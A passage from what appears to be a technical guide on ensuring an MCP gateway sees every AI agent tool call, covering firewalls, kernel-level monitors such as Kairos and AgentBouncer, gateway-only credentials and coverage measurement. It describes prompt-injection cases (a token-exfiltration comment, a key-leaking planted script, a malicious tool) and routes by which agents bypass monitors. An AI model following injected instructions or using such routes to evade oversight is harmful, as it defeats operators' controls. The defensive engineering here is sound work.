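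The third method is a separate network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own network interfaces and routes. If the only route leads to a firewall, all the agent's traffic must pass through it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a private network of this kind between an agent and its firewall. GitHub also considered a namespace with no outside connection, in which a helper program would carry all traffic, but rejected it because MCP servers start further processes, and each would have needed its own setup.

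The strongest method is to intercept requests in the operating system's kernel. A program can't open a file or a connection without making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux can pause selected system calls and let a separate program decide on each one before the kernel carries it out. This covers local file access as well as network traffic. Khan ranked kernel-enforced routes above the alternatives because they don't rely on a developer remembering anything.

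### What a network device can recognize

A firewall that no program can avoid still has to distinguish permitted connections from forbidden ones. Suppose the `tickets-test` entry sends a `delete_ticket` call for ticket 123. What a network device can read depends on whether it opens the encryption:

| What the device reads | What this shows about the call |
|---|---|
| Network address and port | Something on the agent's machine contacted the ticket server's address |
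| Server name, from the start of the encrypted connection | The connection is for `tickets.retailer.example` |
| Headers, after opening the encryption | The request calls `delete_ticket` |
| Body, after opening the encryption | The ticket number is 123 |

By default, GitHub's firewall filters traffic by server name, which the client sends before encryption begins. This method needs no changes to the agent and keeps the connection encrypted from end to end, but it can only allow or block a whole domain.

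GitHub also offers a mode in which the proxy decrypts the agent's traffic. The proxy impersonates the destination, using a certificate authority that the agent's container has to trust. GitHub creates a new authority for each session, makes it valid for at most a day and installs it only in that container. In this mode, the proxy can read everything the agent sends, and programs that accept only one particular certificate stop working.

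A network rule that filters by server name can block the direct ticket call if the gateway and the ticket server have different names. If they share a name, only a device that decrypts the traffic can distinguish them, because the difference is in the URL path.

### The MCP routing headers

The headers that Model Context Protocol has required since July 2026 are called `Mcp-Method`, which goes on every request, and `Mcp-Name`, which goes on tool calls. In the direct ticket call, they would look like this:

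```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: delete_ticket
```

A server that finds a mismatch between the headers and the body must answer with status 400 and error code -32020. *2243 http standardization*, the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers, explains that without this check, a malicious client could name a harmless operation in the header to satisfy a proxy and put a different one in the body for the server to run.

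The proposal lists products that can already act on headers, including the major load balancers and 9 of 11 popular rate limiters. The retailer could therefore block `delete_ticket` with equipment it already owns. It could also look for requests labeled `tools/call` that go somewhere other than the gateway, since these are direct connections.

The headers are inside the encrypted connection, though, so a proxy still has to decrypt the traffic to read them. It also has to decode some names before comparing them with its rules, because clients encode any name that contains non-ASCII characters.

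The headers' reliability depends on the client that writes them and the server that checks them. Clients that use the November 2025 version send neither header, and an unregistered server may not check for mismatches. The proposal warns that a model or a malicious client can influence header values, and that proxies must not rely on them for security decisions.

A bigger limitation is that only MCP messages have these headers. The ticket service probably also has an ordinary web interface, and an agent with a shell tool could delete a ticket through it with a plain web request. That request wouldn't include `Mcp-Name`, so a rule about `delete_ticket` wouldn't match it. A firewall rule that blocks the ticket server's address stops both the MCP call and the plain web request. The headers are useful for sorting traffic from cooperating clients, but the firewall rule is needed to block other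 clients.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows confines an agent

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. It is a good example because GitHub documents both the network rules and the gateway. GitHub's *Security Architecture* for the whole system, a different document from the firewall's, assumes that an attacker may take over the agent's container completely. Three other containers have to keep working if that happens:

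| Container | What it does |
|---|---|
| Agent | Runs the agent and its MCP client |
| Firewall | Sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains |
| API proxy | Carries requests to the model provider, for agents that support it |
| MCP gateway | Starts the MCP servers and passes calls to them |

Each workflow's author lists the domains the agent may reach. GitHub's *Network Permissions* also describes bundles of domains, such as `python` for Python's package registries.

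#### An allowed connection

Suppose the agent wants to read an issue through GitHub's own MCP server:

1. The model requests the `issue_read` tool. The MCP client addresses the call to the gateway at `host.docker.internal:80`, a name for the machine that hosts the containers.
2. The client asks the proxy to connect, since the agent's container has no other way out.
3. The proxy finds the gateway's name on the allowlist and opens the connection.
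4. The gateway checks the call against its rules, which can limit the agent to certain repositories.
5. The gateway passes the call over stdio to the MCP server, which runs in its own container.
6. The issue's text returns by the same route.

The allowlist has to include the gateway's own name. Without it, the agent has no MCP tools at all, so someone will notice the omission quickly.

#### A refused connection

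For a refused connection, GitHub uses the example of a comment on an issue that tells the agent to send an access token to an outside site:

1. The agent follows the instruction and runs a shell command that contacts the site.
2. Rules in the agent's container redirect the connection to the proxy, even if the command is set to skip proxies.
3. The proxy reads the site's name, doesn't find it on the allowlist and answers "403 Forbidden".
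4. The command fails, and the proxy logs the attempt.

A leftover direct entry for an MCP server would fail in the same way, unless the server's domain is on the allowlist. Such a domain is easy to allow by mistake. The firewall's sample command allows `api.github.com`, so an agent started that way could contact GitHub directly as well as through the gateway. Its access there would depend on the credentials it could find.

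Agentic Workflows limits the damage by giving the agent's job read-only permissions. When the agent proposes a pull request, the system saves the proposal. After the agent finishes, one job checks the proposal, and if it passes, another job with write permission opens the pull request.

The firewall also handles most of its own failures safely. If the proxy crashes or the redirect rules fail to load, a second set of rules on the host machine drops the traffic. The firewall fails open only if someone with root access to the host removes those rules. GitHub accepts this because that person could already read the job's secrets and change its code.

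#### Why stdio servers run in containers

The firewall's documentation shows stdio servers running inside the agent's container. In this setup, the firewall can limit where the servers connect, but the agent's calls to them go through a pipe and never reach the firewall.

Agentic Workflows moves these servers behind the gateway. GitHub's gateway specification requires them to run in containers, and *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), GitHub's documentation for the gateway software, explains that the gateway enforces this by rejecting any stdio configuration whose command isn't `docker`. The agent can then reach the servers in the workflow's configuration only over a network and through the gateway, so the second premise holds again for those servers.

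An agent with a shell can still start a program in its own container and exchange messages with it. The gateway receives none of those messages, but the program can reach only files and addresses that the agent could already reach.

The rule guarantees that the server runs in a container, but not that the container isolates it well. The gateway's configuration can pass extra options to Docker, and the documentation's example includes `--privileged`, which removes most of the isolation. The gateway also controls Docker on the host so that it can start the servers, so anyone who took over the gateway would control Docker too.

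### The address that has to stay open

If the retailer applied an equally strict rule to its agent's original 1,000 calls a day, these would be the results:

| Calls a day | Where they go | With the lockdown |
|---:|---|---|
| 400 | Ticket server, through the gateway | Continue |
| 60 | Ticket server, directly | Fail |
| 220 | Local file server, over stdio | Continue, without a decision |
| 150 | Refund function in the agent's program | Fail |
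| 90 | Web search at the model provider | Continue, without a decision |
| 50 | Document connector at the model provider | Continue, without a decision |
| 30 | Billing agent | Depends on where that agent runs |

The 150 refunds fail because the payment company isn't an approved destination. The retailer can move the function behind the gateway, which fixes the problem, or allow the payment company's address, which lets the calls bypass the gateway again. Someone working late to restore refunds will probably allow the address.

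The 140 calls at the model provider are harder to block. The agent can't work without its model, so the firewall has to allow the provider's address, and the provider then makes the searches and connector calls from its own cloud. No rule on the retailer's network can stop these calls without also stopping the agent.

In self-hosted Claude Code sessions, `api.anthropic.com` carries model requests and delivers connectors, and it can also carry the agent's Git traffic if the company lets Anthropic handle it. The session then copies code from GitHub and pushes changes to it through that address, and a built-in tool can open pull requests the same way. Agents could therefore still push code to GitHub even if the company blocked `github.com` completely. This documented feature keeps GitHub credentials off the company's machines, but a firewall that reads only server names would record a code push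 and a model request identically.

Decrypting the traffic at a proxy helps somewhat. The proxy could tell Git traffic from model requests by the request path, and it could refuse any model request that lists a hosted tool. But it could also read every prompt and response, so it would need careful protection.

The API proxy in GitHub Agentic Workflows is well placed for such a check, although GitHub describes it only as routing model traffic and holding credentials or settings. GitHub also warns against relying on it to authenticate callers inside the agent's container. A script the agent downloads could presumably send its own model requests, so turning off hosted search in the agent's settings might not turn it off for everything in the container.

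*Kairos* points out that a company can close the address completely by running the model inside the isolated environment. But the company then can't use models that are hosted only by their providers.

### Checking files and system calls instead of tool calls

Two research systems from late 2026 combine isolation with a decision on each action. Both check what the agent does to files and the network, whatever tool or script it uses.

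#### Kairos

*Kairos*, from October, runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine with three monitored channels: one for the files in its working folder, one for the network, and one for the user's instructions and the agent's replies. A short policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. The monitor can release, refuse or hold an action. A second language model decides on held actions, though a person could do this instead.

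Unlike most gateways, the monitor can hold an action. In the paper's example, an agent follows an online setup guide and adds a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. The script could be legitimate, so the monitor makes the change in a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. When the script runs, it tries to send a private key to an outside site. The policy blocks the request, and the second model discards the script.

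The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 cases of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it.

These results are better evidence about the decisions than about the boundary. AgentDojo's tools exist only as objects in a program's memory, so there were no real files or connections to intercept. Instead, an adapter turned each simulated call into an event that included the tool's name and arguments, information the real monitor wouldn't have.

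Kairos did worse in two harder tests. When an attacker rewrote the hidden instructions over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defense. On open-ended tasks, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%, mainly because later steps depended on actions that the monitor was holding.

On real files and requests, the monitor added only about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per web request. When there was no attack, the second model increased the number of tokens, the units of text that models process and providers bill for, by 17.7%.

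#### AgentBouncer

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents a system from November that uses the kernel interception described above. When a tool makes a system call to open a file, start a program or use the network, Linux pauses the call until AgentBouncer decides whether to allow it. Sixty preset rules allow routine calls, and a language model judges whether the rest are safe and needed for the task. In a typical task, the language model made about 8 of roughly 28,000 decisions.

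System calls reveal little about network traffic. Installing a package and leaking data to an attacker both appear as a connection to some address on port 443. AgentBouncer therefore forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, so the language model can assess the full URL and contents of each request.

Joos and Pradel tested it on 340 attacks, which combined 85 goals with four attack methods: instructions hidden in the task, malicious tools, planted scripts and poisoned code repositories. Unlike the Kairos tests, these ran real attack code, in containers with decoy files. The attack success rate fell from 99.41% to 10.59%, and the agent solved about as many programming tasks as before. With only the preset rules, no attacks succeeded, but the agent solved 8.24% of its tasks.

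Most of the 36 attacks that succeeded were partial steps that didn't look clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The language model also had no access to what a program was writing to a file, which partly explains why 5 of 20 attempts to add malicious code to a shell's startup file succeeded.

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds (79%) and $0.0036 (38%) to each task. This seems acceptable for a coding agent that works unattended, but a customer waiting for an answer about a parcel would notice the delay.

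#### What these monitors see and what they lose

One attack in the AgentBouncer tests used a tool called `validate_patch`. The tool checks the agent's code but also deletes a system file that stores group passwords. A gateway would receive a call to `validate_patch`, approve it and log a success. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run, and the agent finished its task.

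A system-call monitor would also help if the retailer's file server opened the customer addresses along with the file the agent asked for, because the monitor receives a separate request for each file. This works only if the server runs inside the monitored environment.

Rules that are easy to enforce at a gateway are hard to enforce with these monitors. When the agent issues a refund, a monitor at the machine's boundary receives a web request to the payment company, with no tool name and no argument labeled `amount`. To enforce "no refund above 200 dollars", someone would have to write a rule for that company's message format and update it whenever the format changed. *Kairos* calls this the "semantic gap" and acknowledges that its policies can express only some of the rules that a tool-level policy can.

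AgentBouncer recovers some of the meaning by having the agent's program report each tool call, and the model's stated reason for it, before the tool starts. A developer has to add this reporting to the agent, whereas Kairos works with agents that nobody can modify. The report affects only the language model's judgment, so AgentBouncer still intercepts the system calls even if the stated reason is misleading.

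*Kairos* describes checks on tool calls and checks at the boundary as complementary. For the retailer's refunds, the gateway can compare the amount with the limit, and the boundary can block any other route to the payment company.

Neither system covers the model provider. Kairos decrypts and logs the traffic to the provider but always releases it, and AgentBouncer assumes the provider is trustworthy. With either one installed, the retailer's 90 searches and 50 document calls would continue as before.

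## Credentials that only the gateway holds

A company can change the service so that it accepts only credentials that the gateway holds, in addition to controlling the client through managed settings and the network through egress lockdown. Even if the retailer's agent kept its `tickets-test` entry and an open route to the ticket server, the server would refuse its direct calls because they would lack a valid credential.

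The refusal applies wherever a call starts, including places the company's own settings and firewall don't control, such as a personal laptop or the model provider's cloud.

The measure works under three conditions:

1. The service can tell the gateway apart from other callers.
2. No other credential that an agent could use is valid at the service.
3. The gateway never hands its credential to an agent.

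If all three conditions hold, every call the service carries out for an agent has come through the gateway. This applies only to services that require a credential.

### Tokens that work at one service

Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can normally use it, and the requests look legitimate. MCP therefore limits where each token works. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a client has to name the server it wants a token for, and a server has to reject any token that wasn't meant for it. The named recipient is called the token's audience. A ticket call through the gateway involves two tokens:

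| Token | Who holds it | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's | The customer-service agent | The gateway |
| The gateway's | The gateway | The ticket server |

If the agent sends its own token straight to the ticket server, the server refuses the call because the token names the gateway as its recipient. This works only if the authorization server, which issues the tokens, supports binding them to a recipient.

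MCP also forbids servers from passing a client's token on to another service. This applies to gateways, because they act as servers to their clients. If the retailer's gateway forwarded the agent's token anyway, the ticket server would have to accept that token, and the agent could then use it to call the ticket server directly.

The Model Context Protocol security guidance justifies the ban partly because clients that can use their tokens directly at the service behind a server bypass controls such as rate limits, request checks and monitoring. It calls this "Security Control Circumvention" and adds that a server may start as a "pure proxy" and need security controls later. A company that begins with a relay and plans to replace it with a gateway should therefore separate the tokens from the start. Otherwise its agents will already hold tokens that work without the gateway.

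The audience rule limits where a token works but not who can get one. A developer may still be able to sign in to the ticket server, get a token issued for that server and put it in `tickets-test`.

### Which programs can get a token

Before a client can ask for a token, it needs a client ID. The Model Context Protocol specification allows three ways to get one, and they differ in how easily a service can admit only the gateway:

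| Source of the client ID | Can the service admit only the gateway? |
|---|---|
| An administrator registers the client in advance | Yes, by registering nothing else |
| The client publishes a description of itself at a web address, which serves as its ID | Yes, if the authorization server trusts only the gateway's domain |
| The client registers itself automatically | Not without a further check, because other programs can do the same |

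A client ID isn't secret, so the gateway should also have to prove its identity, for example with a secret it shares with the authorization server.

The service can also accept connections only from the gateway's network address, so that a stolen token won't work from any other address. But many programs in a company may share one outgoing address, and an outside service can't distinguish them. The check therefore does little unless the gateway has its own outgoing address.

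Short lifetimes limit the damage when a credential leaks, and MCP recommends them for access tokens. They don't help if the agent can request another token.

### Enterprise-managed authorization

Normally, each user decides through a consent screen which MCP clients may access which servers. An optional MCP extension moves that decision to the company's identity provider, the system through which employees sign in to work applications. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced in June that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta were adopting it.

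Suppose an employee of the retailer wants an AI application to read the returns policy, which an outside document service stores. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes a flow that would go like this:

1. The employee signs in to the application through the identity provider, which gives the application an identity token.
2. The application sends that token back to the identity provider and asks for access to the document service.
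3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the access, it issues a signed statement called an ID-JAG (short for Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant).
4. The application presents the ID-JAG to the document service's authorization server.
5. That server checks the ID-JAG and issues an access token.
6. The application calls the document server with the access token.

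#### Whether it can limit which clients get a token

An ID-JAG states that "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server", according to Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a guide for Python developers. *ID JWT Authz Grant* (Parecki, 2026), the draft standard behind the extension, has the identity provider apply the administrator's policy to the client as well as the user. The service's authorization server must refuse an ID-JAG presented by any client other than the one it names. MCP's Python SDK also requires these clients to have a secret and doesn't let them register themselves. If the retailer approved only its gateway, a coding agent on a laptop couldn't get a token by this route.

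The ordinary sign-in route may still be open, though. The original Model Context Protocol proposal presents the extension as an opt-in alternative for clients, and Parecki's draft advises clients that can't store a secret securely to continue using the ordinary consent screen. The sample authorization server in the Python guide refuses every other kind of sign-in, but a server that also signs users in directly leaves another route open. For an outside service, the supplier decides which kinds of sign-in to accept, so the retailer would have to ask the supplier which ones are available.

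Supabase's *Enterprise-Managed Authentication for MCP* says that each approved client also needs authorization from an owner of the customer's organization before Supabase will issue it a token. Atlassian, whose version is in private beta, checks that the client matches the ID-JAG and then applies its own policy, so it may grant less access than the identity provider approved. WorkOS points out that the extension doesn't help a server that requires no sign-in, because that server never asks for a token.

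#### When the approved client isn't the gateway

The extension controls who gets a token but not how they use it. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes the first implementation, in which an administrator authorizes a connector once and employees can use it as soon as they first open Claude. Claude is the approved client, and its connector calls start in Anthropic's cloud. If the connector has the document service's own address, the retailer has decided who may connect, but none of the calls pass through its gateway. There will probably be more such calls, since employees no longer have to set anything up.

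The retailer can avoid this by making the gateway the approved client. *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, by Posta, Pathan and Kobler, shows how the open-source proxy agentgateway holds the client secrets and makes both token requests for applications that don't support the extension. The ID-JAG then names the employee and the gateway. Parecki's draft doesn't define how to add the agent that made the request, so the gateway has to keep track of which agent made each one.

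The flow also starts with a person signing in, so it doesn't suit the retailer's unattended customer-service agent. The gateway could instead use ordinary OAuth to sign in to the service with its own secret.

Withdrawing access may take longer than an administrator expects, because an access token already issued presumably works until it expires. The tokens in the Python guide last five minutes, and one in Parecki's draft lasts a day. The Model Context Protocol page says that a change at the identity provider takes effect immediately in all clients, but this presumably holds only for new tokens.

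### The Sovereign Execution Broker

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, apply the same idea to cloud infrastructure. Their agents can read the state of the infrastructure and propose changes, such as opening a port in a firewall, but can't make the changes themselves. A separate system reviews each proposal and signs a certificate for the ones it approves. The broker then does the following:

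1. It checks that the requested change matches the certificate and that nobody has used the certificate before.
2. It checks that the certificate is still valid and that the infrastructure hasn't changed too much since the approval.
3. It obtains a short-lived credential for this one change.
4. It makes the change and signs a record of the result.

None of this stops an agent that already has a working credential, as He and Yu acknowledge. The important part is therefore how they configure the infrastructure to refuse everyone else. They describe this for Amazon's cloud (AWS) and for Kubernetes, a system for running containers:

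| | AWS | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| What agents may do | Submit proposals and read | Submit proposals and read |
| What refuses other callers | An organization-wide rule that denies high-risk changes to everyone but the broker and the sessions it creates | Permissions that let only the broker's account change protected resources, plus a check that each change carries a certificate's identifiers |
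| Lifetime of the broker's credentials | 15 minutes, the shortest AWS allows | 60 seconds |

The organization-wide rule is especially useful because it works even if nobody knows where all the old keys are. It blocks these changes from any identity other than the broker's, so a forgotten key with broad permissions should no longer be able to make them.

AWS can't enforce every limit in a certificate. It can restrict a credential to one firewall, for example, but not always to one port. When it can't restrict the port, the request has to go through the broker's proxy, which checks the port before forwarding the request. The retailer would need a similar proxy to limit refunds if its payment company can't restrict a key by amount.

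To test the broker, He and Yu ran 1,000 cases of each of nine kinds of bad request or fault, including missing certificates, reused certificates and a lost connection to the service that withdraws certificates. The broker rejected them all. It added a median of 28 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds to one in AWS, which is acceptable for changes like these. When the researchers withdrew certificates during the tests, the broker began refusing every one within 5.2 seconds.

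These results are good evidence that the broker refuses bad requests it receives, but none of the nine scenarios included a direct call that bypassed it. The safety proof in He and Yu's paper handles direct calls by assuming that agents hold no standing credentials and that the infrastructure rejects every identity outside the broker's path. A company with a gateway has to make the same assumptions, and the evaluation doesn't test them. For such a company, the paper's configuration is probably more useful than its evaluation.

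### Which of the retailer's calls it stops

Suppose the retailer applied this measure to the agent's original 1,000 calls a day, wherever the service supports it:

| Calls a day | Where they go | With credentials that only the gateway holds |
|---:|---|---|
| 400 | Ticket server, through the gateway | Continue |
| 60 | Ticket server, directly | Fail |
| 220 | Local file server, over stdio | Continue, without a decision |
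| 150 | Refund function in the agent's program | Continue, without a decision |
| 90 | Web search at the model provider | Continue, without a decision |
| 50 | Document connector at the model provider | Fail, if the document service can admit only the gateway |
| 30 | Billing agent | Continue |

The 60 direct calls fail once the retailer cancels the token in the `tickets-test` entry. Stopping the 50 document calls is a bigger gain, because the firewall couldn't block them without cutting off the model. The retailer can then give the provider the gateway's address so the agent can still read the documents.

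The file server needs no separate credential to open local files, so there is no credential to move to the gateway. Reading public web pages doesn't require one either.

The refund function already has the credential it uses, a key from the payment company. When the retailer moves the function behind the gateway, it is safest to also get a new key and cancel the old one, so that any copy of the function left in the agent's program stops working.

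Keeping credentials only at the gateway doesn't help with delegation either. The billing agent's calls go through the gateway, and the service receives the gateway's credential no matter who asked for the work. The service's own log may become less informative, because it shows the gateway as the caller for every call unless the gateway passes on the requester's identity, as Snap's does.

### Employees' own logins and old keys

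The ticket system also has to accept employees' credentials, since they open it in a browser. An agent on an employee's laptop may be able to use that employee's browser session, or a personal access token the employee created for a script.

The usual answer is to give people and agents different access. The retailer could let employees sign in interactively, turn off personal access tokens and run agents under accounts that can't access the ticket system. This should work well for the customer-service agent, which runs on its own machine. It works less well for a coding agent that runs under an employee's account, because requests the agent sends with the employee's session look like the employee's own. Such an agent also needs a sandbox that blocks access to the browser's files.

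Old static keys are easier to cancel than to find, because copies may be in configuration files, scripts and the environments of local servers, and a search will miss some. Instead of searching, a company can give the gateway a new key and cancel all the others on a fixed date. This will break some useful programs, perhaps a nightly job that closes old tickets, but the company will learn about unrecorded access when the programs' owners complain.

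The nightly job then needs its own credential, which is another credential that works without the gateway. It should allow only what the job does, and agents shouldn't be able to read it. He and Yu warn that moving an older environment to this arrangement is complex, mainly because somebody has to configure every path for making changes.

### Services that can't restrict their callers

MCP makes authorization optional, and servers handle it differently. Doerrfeld (2026), in *Why MCP Gateways Should Use Existing Authentication Services*, notes that some servers accept only API keys. Such a key often identifies a customer rather than the program using it. The retailer can still give the key only to the gateway, but if someone copies it, the service can't distinguish their requests from the gateway's. Other services may let every user create a key and give administrators no way to prevent it.

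If the company runs a service itself, it can usually put the missing check in front of it. The ticket server could accept connections only from the gateway's address, or from a small proxy that verifies the gateway's token. If a supplier offers neither option for its service, the retailer has to rely on managed settings and network rules, or choose a supplier with better controls.

### What happens if the gateway leaks a credential or fails

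A gateway can leak its credential. It might write tokens to a log that agents can read, or start a local server that inherits its environment. A malicious MCP server could also direct the gateway to send its secret to an attacker's authorization server. MCP's Python SDK prevents this for enterprise-managed authorization by requiring the authorization server's address in the client's configuration and never getting it from the MCP server.

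The more common objection is that the gateway now holds the credentials for every service, so an intruder who takes it over can reach every service. This makes Anderson's requirement that a checker be tamperproof even more important.

Defenders of this arrangement can argue that spreading the same credentials across laptops and configuration files is worse. A gateway that obeys the ban on passing tokens through already needs its own credential for each protected service it connects to, so canceling the other copies gives an intruder at the gateway nothing new. The company can reduce the risk further by having the gateway request a short-lived credential for each task, as He and Yu's broker does, or by keeping the credentials in a separate service, as Snap does.

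This reply is convincing about theft but not about outages. If only the gateway holds valid credentials, agents can't use the protected services while it is down. He and Yu call their broker a single point of failure and recommend running several copies in different data centers.

They also allow emergency accounts for people, with separate sign-in and audit, as long as agents never have access to them. That condition is easiest to break during an outage. If an engineer pastes an emergency key into the agent's configuration to get refunds working again, the agent can bypass the gateway until someone remembers to cancel the key.

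## How to test whether a gateway sees every call

A gateway's coverage is the share of an agent's tool calls that the gateway decided on:

coverage = calls the gateway decided on ÷ all tool calls the agent made

Both counts have to cover the same agent and period. The numerator includes calls the gateway allowed or refused, but not calls that only passed through a relay or were logged in a mode that doesn't enforce rules.

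Coverage is the share of agents' tool calls that pass through the gateway. The gateway's log gives the number that did, but the total has to come from other systems, because the log has no entries for calls that went elsewhere. Coverage calculated from that log alone will be 100%, even if the gateway receives only a tenth of the calls. Surveys of installed servers, such as Snyk's, can't supply the total either, because they count servers, not calls.

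### Counting the retailer's calls

Suppose the invented retailer collects one day's logs for its customer-service agent, one system at a time:

| Log added | Calls in that log | Different calls known so far | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gateway | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| Ticket service | 460 | 460 | 87% |
| Client telemetry | 830 | 830 | 48% |
| Model provider's records | 140 | 970 | 41% |
| Billing agent's log | 30 | 1,000 | 40% |

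The ticket service's log shows the 60 direct calls. Client telemetry, the records a client exports about its own activity, repeats all 460 ticket calls and adds 220 file calls and 150 refunds. The provider's records add 90 searches and 50 document calls. The billing agent's log adds 30 tasks, each counted here as one call.

The calculated coverage is an upper limit as long as nobody counts a call twice, because another log can only add calls to the denominator. But it is easy to count a call twice. For example, Claude Code records web searches as its own tool calls, so the same search could be in both the client's telemetry and the provider's records.

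Totals can also agree by accident. If the gateway had received 460 ticket calls and refused 60 of them, its log and the ticket service's log would both have 460 entries, and the 60 direct calls would go unnoticed. The retailer has to compare the service's log with only the calls that the gateway forwarded.

A single percentage can also lead the retailer to fix the wrong gap first. Putting its file server behind the gateway would raise coverage from 40% to 62%. Putting the refund function there instead would raise it to only 55%, although refunds are far more dangerous than most file reads. The retailer should therefore also calculate coverage for each tool, which is 87% for the ticket server and zero for refunds.

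### What the real records contain

| Part in the example | Real record that could play it | What it can omit |
|---|---|---|
| Client telemetry | Claude Code's export | Server and tool names, and everything from machines where the export is off |
| Ticket service | The service's own audit log | The agent or person behind a shared account |
| Model provider | Tool-call blocks in the provider's responses | Calls whose blocks the application didn't save |
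| Billing agent | Its log of tasks received | Who first asked for the work |

Claude Code can export its records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to a monitoring system. Anthropic documents a `tool_result` event for each tool call that ran, a `tool_decision` event for whether a person or a rule permitted the call, and an `mcp_server_connection` event for connections to MCP servers. Calls that the client rejected appear only in `tool_decision`, so `tool_result` is the better event to count. Anthropic's Agent SDK exports the same data, so this also works for unattended agents.

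By default, the export replaces the names of tools from user-configured servers with `mcp_tool`, so the retailer's 460 ticket calls and 220 file calls would become 680 entries with the same tool name. An administrator can turn on `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` to add the server's name, the tool's name and the arguments, but the arguments may contain customer data. Even then, the documented fields include the server's configured name but not its address, so a configuration entry named `gateway` that pointed to the ticket server would look like the real gateway.

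The connection events are useful even without names because they include the transport. If the retailer expects its agents to use only the gateway's web address, any connection marked `stdio` is worth investigating.

Missing data is harder to notice, because a machine with no recorded calls may still have made many. Claude Code exports no telemetry until someone turns it on, and a repository's settings can turn off a type of record unless managed settings, or a few other sources, already set that option. Managed settings on employees' laptops don't configure telemetry for sessions in Anthropic's cloud. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, has a separate export. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a company that restricts Cowork's network access has to allow the collecting server's domain, or the records are lost without an error.

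Claude Code can also report which managed settings each session applied. This helps an administrator find machines that never received the policy, but it doesn't count calls.

Other clients and services keep different records. Cline's telemetry has an event for each MCP call, with the server and tool names. *Tool Execution*, from the business software company MEGA, describes an event that the company's MCP server emits after every call, with the caller's identifier, the tool and its parameters. The event marks a call as successful if the tool ran, even if the response never reached the client. If the client then retries successfully, the service will have a record of two successes, while the client will have one failure and one success.

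Service logs can also record the wrong caller, as they did in Snap's early tests. The payment company's list is a good independent record of the retailer's refunds, but it also includes refunds made by staff and by the nightly job, so the retailer has to separate those first.

Matching individual calls is more reliable than comparing totals. When tracing is on, Claude Code attaches a trace identifier to the MCP requests it sends over HTTP. If the gateway logs that identifier, the retailer can look for calls that appear in the client's records but not in the gateway's. Traces also place a sub-agent's calls under the call that started it, which shows who delegated the work. But tracing is in beta and off by default, and Claude Code normally omits the identifier when it reaches its model through an address other than Anthropic's. Stdio messages also have no header for the identifier.

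### Path lists, probes and log comparisons

Three kinds of evidence can support a claim that a gateway receives every call:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of all paths, taken from the code | Where calls could bypass the gateway, including paths nobody has used yet | Paths outside the code that someone examined, and later changes |
| Probe that tries a forbidden call | Whether one path was open at one moment | Every path that nobody probed |
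| Comparison of independent logs | Which real calls missed the gateway | Unused paths, and calls that no log recorded |

#### Path lists

A path list for the retailer's agent would include its registered functions, every server in its client's configuration, the hosted tools in its model requests and the agents it can hand work to. It should also include calls that tools make to other tools, such as the one from `close_complaint` to `payments.refund`.

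The list is convincing only if something forces the agent to use only the listed paths. A Python program can open a file or a network connection from almost any line, and a company often can't read the code of an agent it bought.

#### Probes

A forbidden call that succeeds proves there is a gap, but one that fails proves much less, because it may have failed for an unrelated reason. For example, if a tester tries to delete a ticket that doesn't exist, the server returns an error even when no control blocks the call. The tester should use a real test ticket and then find the refusal in the log of the control that was supposed to block the call.

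The tester should also send the call directly from the client instead of asking the model to make it. A model might decline or choose another tool, and then the test wouldn't show whether the path was closed.

The retailer could run one probe for each premise, using test accounts:

| Premise | Forbidden call | Result if the control works |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Delete a test ticket at the ticket server's own address | The server or the firewall refuses |
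| 2 | Ask the local file server to delete a test file | The wrapper refuses |
| 3 | Refund 201 dollars to a test customer | The check on refunds refuses |
| 4 | Send a model request that lists a hosted search | The proxy in front of the model refuses |
| 5 | Have the customer-service agent ask the billing agent for a refund | The gateway refuses the billing agent's call |

These probes are easy to repeat, so the retailer can run them after every change to a client, a server or the network. Each premise needs at least one probe, and may need more because it can fail in several places.

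#### Log comparisons

Comparing logs is the only one of the three methods that measures coverage, because it counts real calls. But as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, unwanted paths don't show up in normal use. If no agent used `tickets-test` during the week of the comparison, the logs would match even though the path was still open.

The logs also have to be independent. If the same framework hook sends calls to a checker and writes the client's log, a function call that skips the hook will be missing from both records, so they will match despite the gap.

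### "Governed MCP" and its list of 59 paths

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway that Son built into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system, and is unusually specific about what the gateway covers. Agents run in a sandbox as WebAssembly programs and can affect the rest of the system only through host functions, which the kernel provides. This makes it possible to list the ways an agent can affect the system, which is much harder to do for a Python program.

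Of the 18 host functions, 15 are basic operations on files, the network, memory, other agents and a database, and 3 are for MCP. An agent can call a tool only through a wrapper that checks with the gateway first, because the function that runs the tool isn't available inside the sandbox.

When the paper first appeared in April 2026, Son claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated". The July revision withdraws that claim. A rebuilt test program counted 59 paths, including system calls from ordinary programs outside the agent sandbox:

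| Kind of path | Total | Gateway decides | No decision needed, according to Son | Ungated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Host functions | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
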